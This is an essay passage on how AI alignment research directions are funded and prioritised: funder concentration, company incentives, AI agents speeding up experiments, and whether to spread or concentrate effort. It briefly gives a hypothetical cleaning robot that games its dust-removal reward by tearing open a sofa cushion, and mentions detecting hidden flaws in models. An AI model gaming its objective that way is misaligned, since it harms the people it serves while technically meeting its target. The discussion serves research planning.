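AI companies employ many of the technical researchers, and a few philanthropic funders support much of the rest. In 2025 the largest of these funders, Open Philanthropy, invited applications for about $40 million in funding across 21 areas of technical research. With so few organisations paying for the work, an agenda can disappear because a handful of grantmakers find it unconvincing, whereas a neural network researcher in 2000 could at least apply to agencies in many countries.

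Companies have a commercial reason to do some alignment work. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust. It might tear open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside, and nobody would buy it, so its maker has to solve that part of the alignment problem before selling the robot. Human feedback made chatbots more useful as well as safer, and debate could help companies train models on tasks that have no answer key.

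*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and does little harm to a model's abilities. Its own method adds synthetic text to the existing training data and requires no new algorithm. A research agenda that calls for a different kind of AI lacks this advantage, and a test that might delay a product's release has even less commercial appeal.

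This shows what the incentives favor, but not how many researchers have changed their work because of them. A headcount can't show that either, so a survey would have to ask researchers what they would work on with guaranteed funding. The sparse autoencoder case is mild evidence against a purely cynical account, since a company team publicly gave up on its own popular project. But companies benefit from dropping tools that don't work, so the case is little evidence of how they would treat agendas that would work but be inconvenient.

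### Cheaper experiments, scarce judgement

In the 1990s, a research direction went untried unless someone spent months or years on it. AI agents can now write the code, run the experiment and draft the report, so neglected directions might become rarer.

Evidence from science in general is mixed. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported "a tilt toward safer questions". Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking AI output. Hall also cautions that the team recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

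Most alignment experiments run on computers, which gives alignment researchers an advantage over biologists. But someone still has to judge whether a result on today's models means anything for stronger ones. Suppose a trial takes twelve weeks and judging it takes four. If agents cut the trial to one week, the total falls from sixteen weeks to five, so the researcher can try only about three times as many directions, even though each trial runs twelve times as fast.

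Agents could also concentrate research effort. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports an analysis of 207,049 research sessions with Claude, which found that scientists used AI most where it already performed well, and less on the problems they considered hardest. In alignment, agents are most useful on agendas where a score can measure progress, such as the training methods Anthropic's agents devised in August. Agendas without a testbed could fall further behind. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists exploring research directions often ask AI what to investigate. If thousands of people ask the same few models that question, they may get similar answers, although nobody has shown that this is narrowing alignment research.

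### Breadth or concentration

Vision researchers adopted neural networks perhaps a year or two late, which delayed useful products. In alignment, the same delay could mean that companies deploy a very capable system before anyone knows how to make it safe. Alignment researchers might also discover their mistake through an accident, rather than through a harmless public contest as vision researchers did.

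Some people conclude that if the field can't risk discovering its mistake late, it should have someone working on each plausible approach now, including those most researchers doubt. Cheap agents and open-weight models make this more practical than it was in 2000. Even a small effort can keep an approach going. A few people continued testing debate after two null results, so better experiments were ready when stronger models arrived.

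The case for concentration starts from the same fear. If there is little time, an approach that needs ten years won't help, and the field should finish the methods that already work on the models companies are building. If 600 researchers were split evenly among a hundred directions, each team would have six people. Six people can run a debate experiment like Elasky and colleagues', but probably not a training run like Google DeepMind's. Even fewer researchers have the experience to tell a good result from a misleading one, so most teams would have nobody who could.

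Which side is right depends partly on whether the directions are *substitutes* or *complements*. Two ways of supervising a model that knows more than its overseers are substitutes, because only one has to work, so concentrating on the best one is a reasonable gamble. Supervising a model and detecting a hidden flaw in it are complements, because failure at either could be disastrous. It is therefore unreasonable to leave hidden flaws to a few people because supervision is going well.

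Within each part of the problem, trying many directions takes the fewest resources early on, when each direction needs only a small trial across several model sizes. Agent foundations can't be tested this way, and the less time there is, the harder it is to justify assigning it people who could be improving a method that companies would use next year.
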